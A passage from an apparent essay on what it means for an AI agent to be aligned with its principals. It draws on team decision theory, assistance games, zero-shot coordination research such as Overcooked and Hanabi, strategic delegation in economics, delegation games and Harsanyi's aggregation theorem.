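For example, suppose the principal and the agent run a shop, and each adjusts the daily bread order after reading a separate forecast. Demand differs from its usual level by a random amount x with variance 1. Each forecast equals x plus an independent error, also with variance 1, and x and the errors are normally distributed. The team's loss is the square of the difference between x and the total adjustment.

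Someone setting the order alone would do best to adjust it by half of their forecast, for an average loss of 1/2. If two people both do this, the average loss is still 1/2, so the second forecast doesn't help. If each adjusts by a third of their forecast instead, the average loss falls to 1/3, as low as if one person had both forecasts. Each person needs to know the other's rule, but not the other's forecast.

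Varaiya calls a set of rules "person-by-person satisfactory" if no member can raise the team's expected utility by changing their own rule alone. Both players going right meets this definition in the first game, so such a set need not be the team's best. Radner found conditions under which it is, and *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) restates them along with later relaxations. The main conditions are that the payoff must be concave and smooth in the members' decisions. Concave means the payoff from a compromise between two combinations of decisions is never lower than the average of their payoffs. On a smooth hill with that shape, someone who can't climb by moving only north-south or only east-west is already at the top.

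The left-right game has two peaks with a valley between them, so it isn't concave. Smoothness matters too. Suppose two movers carry a table at speeds x and y, each between 0 and 10, with a payoff of x + y − 3|x − y|. This payoff is concave, but it has a sharp ridge where the speeds are equal. If both walk at a speed of 4 and only one speeds up by 1, the payoff gains 1 from the extra speed and loses 3 from the mismatch. They can therefore get stuck at a payoff of 8, even though they would get 20 if both walked at full speed.

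Radner also showed that if the payoff is quadratic and concave and all the uncertainty follows normal distributions, some of the best rules are linear, as *Team Decision Problems with Convex Quadratic Constraints* (2015) explains. Each member then only has to multiply their observations by fixed numbers, like the third in the bread example.

### When an action is also a message

Radner's result assumes that no member's action affects what another member observes. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen showed how much depends on this, with a problem that *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020) sets out. A number x₀ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0. The first member sees it exactly and adds u₁, which gives x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The second member sees x₁ with some random noise and subtracts u₂. The team's cost is

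k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)².

So one member knows the number but incurs a penalty for moving it, while the other can move it without penalty but doesn't know its exact value.

Let k be 0.2, and let x₀ have a standard deviation of 5 and the noise a standard deviation of 1. The best linear rules then have an average cost of about 0.96. Suppose instead that the first member moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. The second member can almost always tell which of the two values it is, and subtracts that value. The average cost falls to about 0.40, nearly all of it from the first member's moves. *Joint Communication and Control* (2024) explains that this two-point strategy does better because it makes the signals easier to tell apart.

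Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025) confirm numerically in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* that linear rules are still best for some parameter values. The example also extends beyond normal distributions. Grover and Sahai (2010) show in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* that nonlinear rules can beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor in variants with bounded noise. They also argue that the core difficulty remains when the members have a separate channel for messages. According to Varaiya, linear rules are enough again when each member knows everything that was known to the members whose actions affect what that member observes.

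An agent working with a principal may have to choose actions partly for what the principal will learn from them. The action with the best direct effects may be a poor choice for the team.

### How hard it is to find the best rules

Even if the principal and the agent could meet beforehand and agree on any pair of policies, they would still have to find a good pair, and the number of possible pairs grows very fast with the number of steps. If each has two actions and receives one of two observations after every step, then over five steps each must choose an action for 31 possible histories. That gives each of them 2³¹, or about 2 billion, policies, and more than 4 × 10¹⁸ pairs.

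A single decision-maker can avoid most of this search by working backwards from the last step, because the best action after one history doesn't depend on what they would have done after another. When the principal and agent have different observations, they can't treat the histories separately, because the agent doesn't know which history the principal has seen and so its best action depends on what the principal would do after each of them.

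Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best joint plan over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete for two or more agents that share a goal but observe different things. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it always guessed correctly. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case, because NEXP is provably larger than the class of problems that such algorithms can solve. The same problem for one agent is in the class PSPACE when the agent's observations are incomplete, and has a polynomial-time algorithm when they are complete.

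These results are about the worst case. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified easier kinds of team problem, some of which can be solved in polynomial time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a communication channel turns the team's problem back into a single agent's, but only if it makes all observations public. In the classes Goldman and Zilberstein studied, adding communication did not reduce the worst-case difficulty.

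A channel also helps only if both parties use it in the same way. Suppose a visitor is equally likely to arrive by train or by bus, and only the principal knows which. The principal can raise a red or a green flag before the agent goes to meet the visitor. Both get 1 if the agent goes to the right place and 0 otherwise. If red means train and green means bus, they always get 1, and the opposite code works equally well. If the principal uses one code and the agent the other, they always get 0. There is also an equilibrium in which the principal always raises the red flag and the agent ignores it and goes to the railway station. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because the flag carries no information and the agent would ignore any change in it. They get 0.5 on average, although they have identical interests and a perfectly reliable signal that they lose nothing by using.

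### When only the human knows the goal

An agent with the right goal may not know what that goal requires, because only the principal knows what the principal wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes defining the alignment problem in this situation as a common-payoff game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both their actions and a parameter θ that only the human observes. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it by watching the human. Such games are now usually called assistance games.

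Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual method of learning rewards from behaviour, assumes that the human acts as an expert would if no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example to show that acting this way can teach the robot poorly. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

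Suppose θ is 0.49. A lone expert would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one item of each kind, worth 1. The robot would infer that θ is somewhere below 0.5, most likely well below, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human gives up 0.02 in the first step and gains 4.1 from the robot's production.

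In the best solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). At the lower limit, 92 staples are worth 92 × 51/92 = 51, the same as the human and the robot get by making equal numbers of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward functions. An expert acting alone went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. Demonstrations designed to teach led to lower regret.

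These games are much easier to solve than team problems in general. Each can be treated as a decision problem for a single coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a list of instructions, one for each possible value of θ. Because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't, the number of hidden situations is the number of states times the number of possible values of θ. It also follows that the robot can act optimally by tracking only the current state and its beliefs about θ.

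The reduction yields the best that the two could achieve if they agreed on their policies beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that nobody can program a human to follow such a plan, and they leave the problem of coordination to later work. Suppose, in their example, that the human values only staples. Under the natural code, the human makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, and the total is 92. Under a reverse code, two paperclips mean "make staples", and the total is only 90. Yet the human would do worse by abandoning the reverse code alone, because the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 worthless paperclips. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what the robot should infer from an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what the human would have done with other goals.

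The reduction also requires that both players see the state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) drops this assumption and studies when an assistant takes an action that leaves the human with less informative observations than another action would.

### Agents trained with copies of themselves

Agents often learn multiplayer games through self-play, in which they play with copies of themselves. This works well for competitive games such as chess, where an opponent's unexpected mistake can only help the agent, but in a common-payoff game the other player's mistake hurts both players.

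Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents with human partners in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it for a shared reward of 20. Some agents trained by self-play, some with a population of other agents, and some with a model that imitated people. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, using some to build this model and the rest to build a separate simulated partner for testing. Then 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. Overall, people scored significantly higher with the agents that had trained with the human model. Those agents scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of the others in two.

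In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot. It waited for the person to deliver soup from that pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In another, agents would only walk one way round a ring and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Much of this may have been inexperience rather than a clash of conventions like the one between going left and going right. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained agents separately by self-play and then paired them with each other. They repeated this with training games that began in situations taken from games between strangers, so that those situations would be familiar. Each agent still trained only with itself, so it had no chance to agree on conventions with the others. The researchers also built new kitchens in which only one cook could see the recipe.

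| Kitchen | Training | Score with own partner | Score with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, "Counter Circuit" | Ordinary | 163 | 59 |
| Original, "Counter Circuit" | With added situations | 184 | 140 |
| Hidden recipe, with a button that reveals it at a cost | Ordinary | 154 | −55 |
| Hidden recipe, with a button that reveals it at a cost | With added situations | 156 | −17 |
| Hidden recipe, with feedback only after delivery | Ordinary | 145 | −81 |
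| Hidden recipe, with feedback only after delivery | With added situations | 161 | −55 |

In the original kitchen, most of the gap came from lack of experience, which is a limit on capability. The hidden recipes caused a real coordination problem. Pairs that had trained together invented codes, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, and strangers either didn't understand these codes or cooked the wrong dish. None of the four training methods that Gessler and colleagues tried closed the gap in the kitchens with hidden recipes.

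One of the four was Other-Play, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues had designed to prevent arbitrary codes. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) illustrates it with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and if they pull the same lever, both get its payoff, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine. But the nine are interchangeable, so two agents trained separately will match only one time in nine, for an average payoff of 0.11. They would do far better to pull the tenth lever, which a pair trained together would never choose. Other-Play finds the tenth lever by randomly relabelling, during training, everything the designers know to be interchangeable, so that an agent can't rely on its partner to pick the same one of the nine.

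Hu and colleagues tested this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only limited hints. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 24.0 with their training partners but 2.5 with agents from other training runs. One agent would hint at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner would take it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play, which shuffled the colours during training, raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.3, and to 22.1 when combined with an extra training task. Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two agents, averaging 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The sample is small, but the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on only three.

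Other-Play works only if the designers can list what is interchangeable. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got competitive results without such a list by training a series of agents, each responding to the one before. Others have varied the training partners or the environment. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to handle several conventions, and in one *Overcooked* kitchen people scored more with it than with an expert human partner. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, used only self-play but trained across a huge range of kitchens. Their agents worked better with people than did agents trained in one kitchen with a varied population of partners.

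Zhang, Liang and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). Their agent scored higher than five rivals in games with 73 people in two of the original kitchens. Another of their tests is more informative, because Gessler and colleagues found that conventions matter little in those kitchens. In this test, which is similar to the left-right game, two agents had to go to the same goal out of two. With new partners and new goal locations, agents trained by Jha's method scored about half as much as agents trained by Zhang's.

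### A building assistant in Minecraft

Early work on assistance games used tiny examples, with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person has a plan of a house that the assistant can't see. Both gain 1 point for each block that either one places or removes correctly, and both lose 1 point for each mistake.

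A standard learning algorithm produced an assistant that did almost nothing, probably because early guesses about an unknown house are usually wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, along with other changes, helped a little. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant would no longer share the human's payoff and might gain by stopping the human from building. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the house plan and the human's next actions, and uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves.

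In the first test, a simulated human needed 245 actions to build a house alone, 241 with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, and 179 with AssistanceZero, because AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house. Real people then built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human helper 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after someone broke one or two wrong ones.

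AssistanceZero treats the human's policy as fixed and finds a good response to it. This doesn't solve the problem of choosing between equilibria, and it makes the assistant's success depend on the model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, and the best assistants came from those that combined imitation of people with planning. Their data came from 18 recorded sessions with five people, which was enough for this game, but a person who builds in an unusual way might get less help.

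Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with a conversation as the game and the user's task as the hidden goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) considers a human and an assistant who meet repeatedly and learn separately, and gives efficient algorithms that earn close to a fixed fraction of what the best joint policy would have earned. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains coding assistants to increase the user's ability to bring about changes and to let the user make important decisions, without inferring the user's goal. This raised a simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over a standard fine-tuned assistant.

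### Is a common-payoff game the right model of perfect alignment?

If the agent's utility function represents the same preferences as the principal's, a positive affine transformation makes their payoffs identical. The strict definition therefore implies that when both parties act, they are playing a common-payoff game. Constant-sum games are the opposite extreme, because whatever one player gains, the other loses. The correlation between the two players' payoffs is a natural measure of alignment, and it is 1 in common-payoff games and −1 in constant-sum games.

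But correlation ignores what the players actually do. It is also symmetric, so it can't describe a pair in which one player always helps the other and gets nothing back. An alternative measure holds the principal's action fixed and asks how good the agent's action was for the principal, compared with the best and worst things the agent could have done:

(actual payoff − worst payoff) / (best payoff − worst payoff).

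In the left-right game, an agent that goes right when the principal goes right scores (6 − 0)/(6 − 0) = 1 on this measure, although the pair could have had 10 by both going left. An agent that goes right when the principal goes left scores 0, although it wants exactly what the principal wants. If the principal goes left with probability 3/8, both of the agent's actions give the principal an expected utility of 3.75, so the score is 0/0, which is undefined.

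The alternative measure can also give a score of 1 to a player in a constant-sum game who does whatever is best for the other player. One objection is that the game isn't really constant-sum, because the payoffs leave out the player's wish to help. I think this objection is right if the payoffs are utilities in the sense of the strict definition, since those should include everything the player cares about. If the payoffs are amounts of money or points, a player may have good reasons not to maximise them, and the measure is then useful for describing how the player acts.

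Neither measure detects that two players are stuck on the right. Detecting it requires comparing their payoff of 6 with the 10 that the best *pair* of actions would bring, and neither player's goals cause the shortfall. A driver who moves from Britain to France keeps the same utility function but still has to change sides of the road. A common-payoff game is a good model of shared goals, but an agent also needs to know how its principal will act and interpret the agent's actions. Its designers have to get that information from somewhere other than the utility function, such as records of how people behave or a chance to talk.

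## Would a principal ever do better with an agent whose utility differs?

A principal can gain from an agent that wants something the principal doesn't, because other people may change their behaviour once they see which agent the principal has chosen. A burglar who sees a vicious dog in the yard tries the next house, even if the dog's owner would never hurt anyone.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes two ways a principal can do better in negotiations with an agent whose utility differs from its own. One is to give the agent instructions that it can't change. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a company and the seller knows it. If the directors authorise their buyer to pay no more than $16,000 and can't meet again for months, a seller who knows this has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

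The other way is to use an agent with incentives of its own. After a car accident, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen because it has a reputation to maintain for later accidents. Suppose a lawsuit would cost 12 and win 10. The citizen would not sue, and the other driver knows it. An insurer that also gains 5 in reputation would sue, so the other driver has a reason to settle.

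### Two firms and their managers

In the 1980s economists applied this idea, now called strategic delegation, to competing firms. John Vickers published a model in 1985, and *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) studied the contracts that owners would write for their managers.

Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. The price is 12 minus their total output. Each owner appoints a manager, and the two managers then choose their outputs, q₁ and q₂, at the same time. If the first firm's manager cares only about profit, she maximises (12 − q₁ − q₂)q₁ by choosing q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. If both managers care only about profit, each firm produces 4, the price is 4, and each owner earns 16.

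Now suppose the first owner visibly appoints a manager who values every unit sold at 3, on top of the profit. This manager maximises (12 − q₁ − q₂)q₁ + 3q₁ and so chooses q₁ = (15 − q₂)/2. The rival's manager follows the same rule as before, but expects the first firm to produce more, so produces less. The outputs are 6 and 3, and the price is 3. The first owner earns 18 and the rival earns 9.

The rival can do the same. If the managers value each unit at an extra k₁ and k₂, the first firm produces (12 + 2k₁ − k₂)/3 and the price is (12 − k₁ − k₂)/3. The first owner's profit, output times price, is highest when k₁ = (12 − k₂)/4, which is 3 if the rival's manager cares only about profit. When both owners choose their best k, each chooses 2.4, each firm produces 4.8, and the price falls to 2.4. Each owner then earns 11.52, less than the 16 they earned with managers who shared their goal. But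 neither owner gains by being the only one to return to a profit-maximising manager, because that owner would earn just 10.24 while the rival's manager still had a k of 2.4.

Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete by setting prices for slightly different products, owners want the opposite kind of manager, one who gains less from a sale than the firm does. Suppose each firm sells 12 minus twice its own price plus the rival's price. Profit-maximising managers charge 4 and earn 32 for each owner. Each owner would rather have a manager who treats every sale as if it cost about 0.55. If both owners have such managers, prices rise to 4.36 and each owner earns 33.3, at the customers' expense.

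These gains depend on the rival seeing the appointment. If the rival doesn't know about the manager with the bonus of 3, it keeps producing 4. The manager expects this and produces 5.5, the price drops to 2.5, and the owner earns 13.75, less than 16.

The appointment must also be hard to revoke. Once the rival has settled on 3 units, the first owner would like to overrule the manager, produce 4.5 and earn 20.25. A rival that expected this would not have settled on 3. Schelling points out that even a binding contract with a third party may not be enough, because the other side can pay the third party to cancel it. Both sides may also commit to incompatible positions and reach no deal.

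### A central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does

In monetary policy, workers and firms respond to the choice of agent. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) argued that society can benefit from a central banker who puts more weight on stable inflation, relative to employment, than society does.

After workers and firms have agreed on wages, a central bank can raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than anyone expected. Workers and firms know this, so they set higher wages in advance. The result is more inflation and, on average, no more employment. If workers and firms know that the banker hates inflation, they expect less of it and agree on smaller wage increases.

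A simple version of the model shows the trade-off. Employment differs from its normal level by the amount of unexpected inflation plus a random shock, whose standard deviation is 2 points. Society's loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the gap between employment and a target 2 points above normal. The banker sees the shock and then minimises the same loss, but with w times the weight on inflation. If people expect inflation of πᵉ, the banker chooses

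(πᵉ + 2 − shock)/(1 + w),

and people's expectations are right on average only when πᵉ = 2/w.

| Banker's weight on inflation (w) | Average inflation | Standard deviation of employment | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society) | 2% | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 0.67% | 1.5 | 6.9 |
| Infinite | 0% | 2.0 | 8.0 |

The banker who shares society's goals is the worst of the three. A banker who cares only about inflation does better but lets every shock have its full effect on employment. The best weight on inflation here is about 3.2. Rogoff likewise found that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, and that keeping inflation low makes employment vary too much when shocks are large.

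A heavier weight on inflation may not be the best way for the banker to differ from society. *Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that a lower inflation target works better if swings in output and unemployment don't persist. In the example, a banker with society's own weights but a target of −2% produces no inflation on average and responds to shocks as society would like. Society's loss falls to 6, the same as if it could commit to the best rule in advance. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, reply that a heavier weight can still help if wage setters learn something about a shock before they sign contracts. The temptation to inflate then varies, and the government may not be able to cancel it with a target. Both papers recommend a banker whose objective differs from society's.

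### Advisers who disagree

The ally principle in political science is that a boss should delegate to the subordinate whose goals are most similar to the boss's own. Hammond, Glazer and Bendor (2001), in *Theories of Delegation*, survey when rational bosses will follow it. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) proves a version for a principal who either decides or hands the decision to an agent with private information. If the agent's information is held fixed, a more misaligned agent never makes the principal better off.

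The principle can fail when the assumptions change. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that many results about delegation depend on a neglected assumption that uncertainty is the same whichever policy the agent picks. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, found that the principle fails for small changes in bias when the world has finitely many states and the agent's bias is moderate.

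Another reason to avoid a close ally is that someone who agrees with you may not bother to investigate. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) study an adviser who has the same preferences over decisions as the decision maker but different beliefs. Suppose a mayor wants a flood wall exactly as high as the worst flood, and the loss is the square of the error. The mayor expects a flood of 3 metres and the adviser expects 4, each with a variance of 1. The adviser can run a survey accurate enough to move each person's estimate halfway towards its result.

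For an adviser who agreed with the mayor, the survey would be worth 0.5, the amount by which it reduces the variance. The adviser who expects 4 metres also expects the survey to persuade the mayor, moving the mayor's estimate from 3 to 3.5 on average. This shrinks the gap between their estimates from 1 to 0.5 and its square from 1 to 0.25, a reduction of 0.75. The survey is then worth 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 to this adviser, who will work harder to complete it.

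However, this adviser may hide a result that points to a low wall. Che and Kartik prove that the decision maker should still choose an adviser with at least a slightly different opinion, because when the difference is small, the gain from extra effort outweighs the loss from hidden evidence. If the adviser also makes the decision, there is nobody to persuade, so a like-minded adviser is best.

A difference in preferences doesn't have the same effect. An adviser who shares the mayor's beliefs but wants the wall 1 metre higher than the flood has no reason to expect the survey to reduce their disagreement about the wall's height. If the mayor will see the result anyway, the survey is worth only 0.5 to the adviser. But a difference in preferences can help offset a difference in beliefs. If the adviser who expects 4 metres also wants the wall half a metre below the flood, the adviser and the mayor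 will want the same wall after any survey result, so the adviser has no reason to hide the result. The survey is still worth 0.75 to that adviser.

Biased preferences can also be useful on their own. In *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), an agent can investigate at a cost before deciding, and the principal forbids a range of decisions around the one the agent would favour without investigating. Under certain conditions on the cost, the principal does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one.

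These results are weaker evidence against the strict definition than they may seem, because in both models the agent bears the cost of investigating. An agent with exactly the principal's utility function would give that cost only as much weight as the principal does. Even the "unbiased" agents therefore differ from the principal, and the bias makes up for that difference.

### When every principal has a perfect match

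In the duopoly, both owners would have been better off if neither had distorted their manager's goals. But managers who share their owners' goals earn only 16 for each owner, less than the 18 each would get if both firms produced 3.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study this problem in general. A delegation game has several principals, each with one agent, and only the agents act. Every outcome has a payoff for each agent and another, possibly different, for each principal. Sourbut and colleagues give each game four kinds of score between 0 and 1:

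| | One agent | All agents together |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | How similar the agent's preferences are to its principal's | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another's |
| Capability | How well the agent responds, by its own measure, to what the others do | How far the agents get beyond their worst equilibrium, towards the highest total payoff |

They measure an agent's alignment with its principal by putting both utility functions into a standard form, much as STARC does for rewards, and subtracting half the distance between them from 1. The score is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. With the standard form used in their experiments, utilities of (1, 0.6, 0) and (1, 0.2, 0) give a score of 0.78. An agent's capability is the share it achieves of the difference between its worst and best possible responses. Any one of the four scores can take any value while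 the others stay the same.

Their example has two self-driving cars that choose between an autobahn, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion reduces the value for each by 3 on the autobahn or 2 by the beach. Suppose the passengers value the trips in exactly this way. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took turns on the autobahn, each passenger would get 4 on average.

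The losses can be much larger. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even if every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and perfectly capable, and the game has only one equilibrium, the principals can lose almost everything there is to lose. Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each principal gets 99, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, its principal gets 100 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other agent does, defecting gets an agent's own principal 1 more, so both agents defect and each principal gets 1 instead of 99.

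Agents that have their principals' utility functions can reach a bad outcome even when their interests nearly coincide. Suppose two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both principals receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the principal whose agent named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Each agent wants to undercut the other by 1, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. If the numbers could go up to a million, the bonus would hardly matter compared with the shared payoff, but the equilibrium would still be 2.

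Mismatched agents could help both principals in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each principal visibly appoints an agent that values mutual cooperation at 101 instead of 99. Each agent now prefers to cooperate if the other does, and neither principal would gain by switching to an exactly matched agent, which would always defect and bring the payoffs back to 1. The agents may still both defect, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

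If the agents are fully capable, both individually and together, they reach the highest total of their *own* utilities, which need not be the highest total for their principals. Suppose one plan gives two principals 4 and 0 and another gives them 3 and 3. If the first agent's utilities are ten times its principal's, the agents compare 40 + 0 with 30 + 3 and choose the first plan. Multiplying a utility function by ten leaves its owner's preferences unchanged, but it changes the agents' choice here because they add their utilities.

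Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes, held three of the scores at 0.9 and varied the fourth. The principals' average payoff rose with each score. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. They also tried to estimate the scores from samples of play, and found this much easier for alignment than for capability. Those estimates used the payoffs of both agents and principals, which designers of real systems would rarely have.

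### Are such agents only tools?

A defender of the strict definition can reply that the principal's goals never change in any of these cases. The owner of the firm wants profit and uses the output-loving manager as a tool for getting it. If the owner asked an agent with exactly the owner's utility function to hire a manager, it would hire the same one.

The owner might not need to hire anybody. If it could publicly bind itself to produce 6 units, it would earn the same 18 while caring only about profit. The owner benefits from the commitment, and hiring a manager with different goals is one way to make it. So the examples don't show that the principal's utility function is the wrong standard for judging results, since the owner needs that function to judge 18 better than 16.

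But the definition is about the agent that chooses the actions, and accepting the reply means giving up the claim that this agent should always have its principal's utility function. A well-informed principal may turn down an agent with exactly the same utility function when others are watching and that agent cannot commit itself in advance.

A manager chosen for their effect on a rival suits only some circumstances, as does a reward tuned to a limited agent. If the rival goes out of business, the manager with the bonus of 3 produces 7.5 units and earns 33.75, whereas one who cared only about profit would produce 6 and earn 36. The owner would then want to replace the manager, but the appointment influenced the rival only because it was hard to revoke.

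## Can one agent match several principals at once?

Several principals may have to share one agent. Suppose Ann and Bob ask their robot to book them a holiday together in the mountains, in a city or on a beach. Ann's utilities for these are 1, 0.4 and 0, and Bob's are 0, 0.7 and 1. No single utility function can represent both people's preferences, because they would then have to agree about every gamble, and Ann likes the mountains best while Bob likes the beach best.

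Under the strict definition, no agent can be aligned with two principals who disagree, as Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. The robot could be aligned with the couple if the couple had preferences of its own, but someone would have to construct those preferences from Ann's and Bob's.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi showed that a few plausible conditions settle most of how to do this. The theorem comes from Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a version about what is good for people, which works equally well for preferences. It has three premises:

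- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- If everyone likes one gamble at least as much as another, so does the group, and if someone also likes it more, the group prefers it. This is the Pareto condition.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with a positive weight for each member. (Harsanyi's original condition covered only cases where everyone is indifferent, which allows zero and negative weights.)

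The proof is short if Ann and Bob can each receive something separately. Let both their scales run from 0 for the worst thing they could get to 1 for the best. Let W(a, b) be the group's utility when Ann gets something worth a to her and Bob gets something worth b to him, with W(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two gambles on a fair coin. In one, heads brings a for Ann and b for Bob, and tails brings nothing for either. In the other, heads brings a for Ann alone, and tails brings b for Bob alone. Both gambles give Ann a 50% chance of a and Bob a 50% chance of b, so both people are indifferent. By the Pareto condition the group is indifferent too, which means that

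½W(a, b) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b),

and so W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).

Ann's utility of a also means that she is indifferent between what she gets and a gamble that yields her best outcome with probability a and her worst otherwise. If Bob gets 0 in any case, the group must share her indifference, so W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob, and therefore

W(a, b) = a × W(1, 0) + b × W(0, 1).

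The weights are W(1, 0) and W(0, 1), the group's utilities for giving one person their best outcome and the other their worst. A couple on a shared holiday can't vary their outcomes separately. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that a weighted sum can still be derived in such cases with harder algebra, but the weights may no longer be unique.

### How much Bob's numbers should count

The theorem does not determine the weights. The plain sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities is (1, 1.1, 1), so the robot books the city. Multiplying Bob's numbers by three gives (0, 2.1, 3), which changes none of Bob's choices. But the sum is now (1, 2.5, 3), and the robot books the beach. If the robot multiplies Bob's numbers by k, it chooses the city when k is between 0.86 and 1.33, the mountains when k is lower and the beach when k is higher. The robot cannot learn what k should be by watching Ann and Bob make their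 own choices.

Here is what five ways of setting the scale would do:

| How to set the scale | k | Holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 1 | City |
| Equal variance | 0.98 | City |
| Equal totals | 0.82 | Mountains |
| Noticeable steps of pleasure (20 for Ann, 60 for Bob) | 3 | Beach |
| Bargaining from each person's worst holiday | 0.86 | City five times in six, otherwise mountains |

Equal range gives each person's best option a 1 and their worst a 0. This assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everybody, even if Bob would be happy anywhere and Ann would be miserable on a beach. It also lets options that nobody wants affect the result. Suppose the travel agent adds a camping trip, worth 0 to Ann and −1 to Bob. Rescaling Bob's numbers to run from 0 to 1 gives 0.5 for the mountains, 0.85 for the city and 1 for the beach. This halves k, so the robot books the mountains.

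Equal variance scales everyone's utilities to have the same spread across the options. This assumes people's preferences are equally strong on average, and someone has to decide which options to average over. Adding the camping trip lowers k to 0.53, so the robot again switches to the mountains.

In part of their analysis, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's utilities add up to 1. Ann's numbers add up to 1.4 and Bob's to 1.7, so making the totals equal sets k to 1.4/1.7. This gives Bob less influence because he also likes the city.

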